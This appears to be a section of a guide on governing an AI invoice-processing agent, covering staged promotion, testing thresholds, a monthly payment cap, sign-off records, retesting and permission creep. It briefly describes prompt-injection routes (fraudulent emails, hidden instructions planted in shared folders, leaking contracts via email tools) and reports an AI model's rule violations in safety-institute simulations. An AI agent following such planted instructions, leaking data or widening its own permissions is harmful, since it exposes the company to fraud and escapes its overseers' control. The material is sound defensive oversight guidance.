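An organisation can also widen access by adding users, tools or systems. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, first gave coding assistants only to its own staff, for low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. During that phase, it built central logging and a way to connect to approved tools. It is now extending the assistants to other agencies, with contractors to follow, and adding tools gradually. For the invoice agent, the company should make one change at a time where it can. If it adds a tool and 200 suppliers in the same week, it will struggle to tell which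 change caused a new kind of mistake.

The Cloud Security Alliance's conditions for promotion are a useful start but have gaps. The four-week period would cover about 8,000 invoices for the fictional company, but only 20 for an agent that handles five a week. A clean record on 20 cases is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. The framework also requires accuracy above 95% before an agent may act by itself, which would allow almost 20 mistakes a day at 400 invoices a day. The company needs a separate and much stricter limit for serious mistakes, such as a draft to a fraudster's account.

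A bigger problem is that the framework requires adversarial testing too late, only for the highest level of autonomy. A fraudster's email could reach the invoice agent on its first day with the real mailbox, so the company should test the agent against attacks before connecting the mailbox.

### The invoice agent's stages

The figures in the table are illustrative. A "false account" is any bank account that doesn't belong to the supplier.

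| Stage | Newly at risk | Evidence that admits the agent | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stand-ins | Test machines | The boundary checks pass | Any route out of the environment |
| 2. Read-only | Real prices and bank details | 3,000 test invoices with no draft to a false account, and repairs for every weakness that hired attackers found | Real data reaches an unapproved destination |
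| 3. Suggestions | Staff judgement | 4,000 real invoices, with at least 99% of amounts and account numbers read correctly | Any suggestion to pay a false account |
| 4. Drafts with approval | The ledger, and money if a reviewer misses a mistake | 10,000 suggestions, none to a false account, and other mistakes below 3% | Any unflagged draft to a false account, or reviewers miss more than 5 of 50 planted mistakes |
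| 5. Batch release | Up to €50,000 a month | 2,500 drafts, none to a false account | Any payment to a false account |

In the second stage, the agent can't change anything, but hidden instructions in real emails could end up in its notes. The company should therefore delete the notes or have someone check them before each promotion.

In the third stage, accountants process every invoice as usual without seeing the agent's suggestion, because if they saw it they might simply agree, which would make the comparison worthless. A third person then reviews the disagreements. Suppose the agent and the staff disagree on 300 of the 10,000 invoices, and the agent is right on 90, the staff on 190, and neither on 20. The agent then made at least 210 mistakes (2.1%) and the staff at least 110 (1.1%). The third person should also check a sample of the invoices where the agent and the staff agreed, since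 both may have made the same mistake.

An agent that makes about twice as many mistakes as the staff could still be good enough for the next stage. If nearly all of its 210 mistakes were unnecessary holds, they would waste time but lose no money.

Few real invoices are fraudulent, so even 10,000 of them provide little evidence of how the agent handles a fake request to change bank account details. Testers can include as many frauds as they like in the stand-in tests, so those tests have to continue alongside the real work.

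In the fourth stage, the agent creates up to 100 real drafts a day, each for at most €1,000. A person approves every draft and every outgoing email. The company excludes suppliers whose bank details have changed in the last 90 days.

The Cloud Security Alliance would count a high approval rate here as evidence for promotion. In its healthcare example, staff approved more than 95% of the agent's recommendations without changes. But IMDA warns that people who rarely override an agent, or who respond very quickly, may be approving without looking. Planting 50 known mistakes among the drafts helps show whether a high approval rate comes from an excellent agent or inattentive reviewers. The accounting system must block payment of the planted drafts in case a reviewer approves one.

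In the fifth stage, payment drafts of up to €500 that pass every fixed check go into a batch, which an accountant releases without reading each one. The company should therefore treat these payments as unreviewed. Larger drafts and exceptions still need individual approval. The only email the agent may send by itself is a fixed acknowledgement to suppliers.

A person should approve every promotion, but demotion can be automatic. The Cloud Security Alliance requires automatic demotion after any significant incident at the highest level, and the six agencies recommend rules that restrict an agent's permissions as soon as it behaves unexpectedly. How far back the agent goes depends on the cause. An agent that misreads an invoice layout might go back to making suggestions, but one that leaks real data should lose access to that data until engineers have found the fault.

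### How a monthly cap limits the loss

Suppose 6,000 of the company's 10,000 monthly invoices are for €500 or less and average €250, for a total of €1.5 million. The €50,000 cap allows about 200 of them into the batches. If a bad payment loses the whole amount, the expected loss is the failure rate multiplied by the value released.

| Failure rate | Expected monthly loss with the cap | Expected monthly loss without it |
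|---|---:|---:|
| 0.03% | €15 | €450 |
| 0.1% | €50 | €1,500 |
| 1% | €500 | €15,000 |
| 100% | €50,000 | €1,500,000 |

The last row represents an attacker who has found a trick that works every time. The 2,500 clean drafts put an upper bound of about 0.12% on the failure rate for invoices like those in the test, but that bound doesn't cover a new attack. The cap still limits the damage from one, because no failure rate can produce a loss larger than the amount released. The cap is therefore useful even to someone who shares the agencies' doubts about testing.

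The cap works only if the accounting system enforces it and the agent can't change it. It should cover any 30-day period rather than a calendar month, or the agent could send €50,000 on 31 March and another €50,000 on 1 April. Even then, a fraud that nobody notices for two months could cost the company €100,000. The cap also doesn't limit the harm from other failures, such as a leaked price list.

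A low cap also makes the agent less useful, since 5,800 of the 6,000 small invoices still need individual approval. The company can raise the cap gradually, but each increase should be an amount it could afford to lose, however good the test results are.

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company in IMDA's guide, sets a ceiling of this kind for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director declares a maximum transfer equal to total base salaries plus a margin. Hardware-protected software then checks every action against the limits. Payroll is predictable, so the ceiling can be tight. Supplier invoices vary much more, so the invoice company has to base its ceiling on the loss it can bear.

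### The approval record

Each promotion should leave a record that someone who wasn't involved can understand. This is an illustrative one for the fourth stage.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent and owner | Invoice agent, owned by the head of accounts |
| Versions tested | Model, harness, instructions, tools and policy rules |
| Permissions | Read orders, and create drafts of up to €1,000 for existing suppliers |
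| Evidence | 10,000 suggestions compared with staff decisions, including all 210 mistakes |
| Remaining risks | A fraud that passes every check and convinces the reviewer |
| Stop conditions | Any unflagged draft to a false account |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027 |
| Signatures | Head of accounts, lead engineer and head of security |

The Cloud Security Alliance requires the technical and business owners to sign off on every promotion. The security team must also sign off before the agent may act by itself, and a risk committee must do so before it may work independently. If the agent reads strangers' emails, having the security team sign off from the second stage would be safer. The finance director should sign off on the cap because they would have to explain the loss.

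IMDA notes that some risk always remains and that the organisation must decide whether it is tolerable. A written record of the remaining risks makes it harder for the signatories to claim later that they were not told. The company should also use this record to explain why it has gone beyond the agencies' limit of low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

A full record for every small agent would take too much time. The pharmaceutical company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, sorts agents into five levels by factors such as their permissions and human oversight. Agents at the lowest levels get a quick review, while those at the highest need a review of their technical design and, where appropriate, testing.

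### Changes that require new tests

An approval covers only the system the company tested. A new model can change any part of the agent's behaviour, so it requires the full set of tests. A new tool needs testing alongside the agent's existing tools, because a harmless tool for reading contracts becomes a way to leak them if the agent can also send email. A new data source may give outsiders another way to influence the agent. If suppliers can upload files to a shared folder, for example, testers should plant hidden instructions there and check whether the agent follows them before it gets regular access. A new permission counts as a promotion to a higher stage of access, even if it looks like a minor setting, and should require the same evidence and signatures.

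IMDA recommends deciding in advance which events start a review, including changes in the business, in the law or in the agent's performance. It suggests a light review for small edits to the agent's instructions and a full one for a new model or more autonomy. This saves effort, but small edits can greatly change how an agent behaves. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, a clearer rule about internet access prevented nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's violations, and removing a sentence could presumably lead to more violations. Even a light review should therefore include rerunning the fixed set of attacks and some ordinary invoices.

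The old version can keep its permissions during the tests, as long as the company can still run it. If the provider has already withdrawn the old model, the new one should start by only making suggestions.

### How permissions accumulate

An agent can end up with broad access without anyone deciding to grant it. The six agencies call this scope creep, and give the example of an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Access can also build up slowly. Suppose that in March someone lets the invoice agent read contracts to settle a price dispute. In June, a colleague adds it to a group that can email customers. In September, the IT team gives everyone in the accounts role the right to edit supplier records, and the agent inherits it. Each change had a good reason, but the agent can now read confidential contracts, email outsiders and change bank details.

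People rarely notice when an agent has a permission it doesn't need, whereas a missing permission is noticed because the agent's work stops. If each permission expires after, say, 90 days unless someone renews it, the ones people forget about will lapse. Short-lived credentials aren't enough, because a broker will keep issuing new ten-minute tokens for as long as the underlying permission exists.

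IMDA recommends limiting an agent's authority to a set time or session and tracking all agents' permissions in one central system. The six agencies also advise against letting agents change their own permissions. If an agent passes work to another agent without specific approval, the delegation should have an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom.

A permission that expires at the end of the financial year could leave hundreds of suppliers unpaid, so the owner needs a reminder a few weeks before. Owners can also start renewing permissions out of habit, as with any other approval. It helps to show the owner when the agent last used each permission and to remove any that it hasn't used since the last renewal. The owner should also review all the permissions together, since access to the contracts, the customer emails or the supplier records looked reasonable alone.
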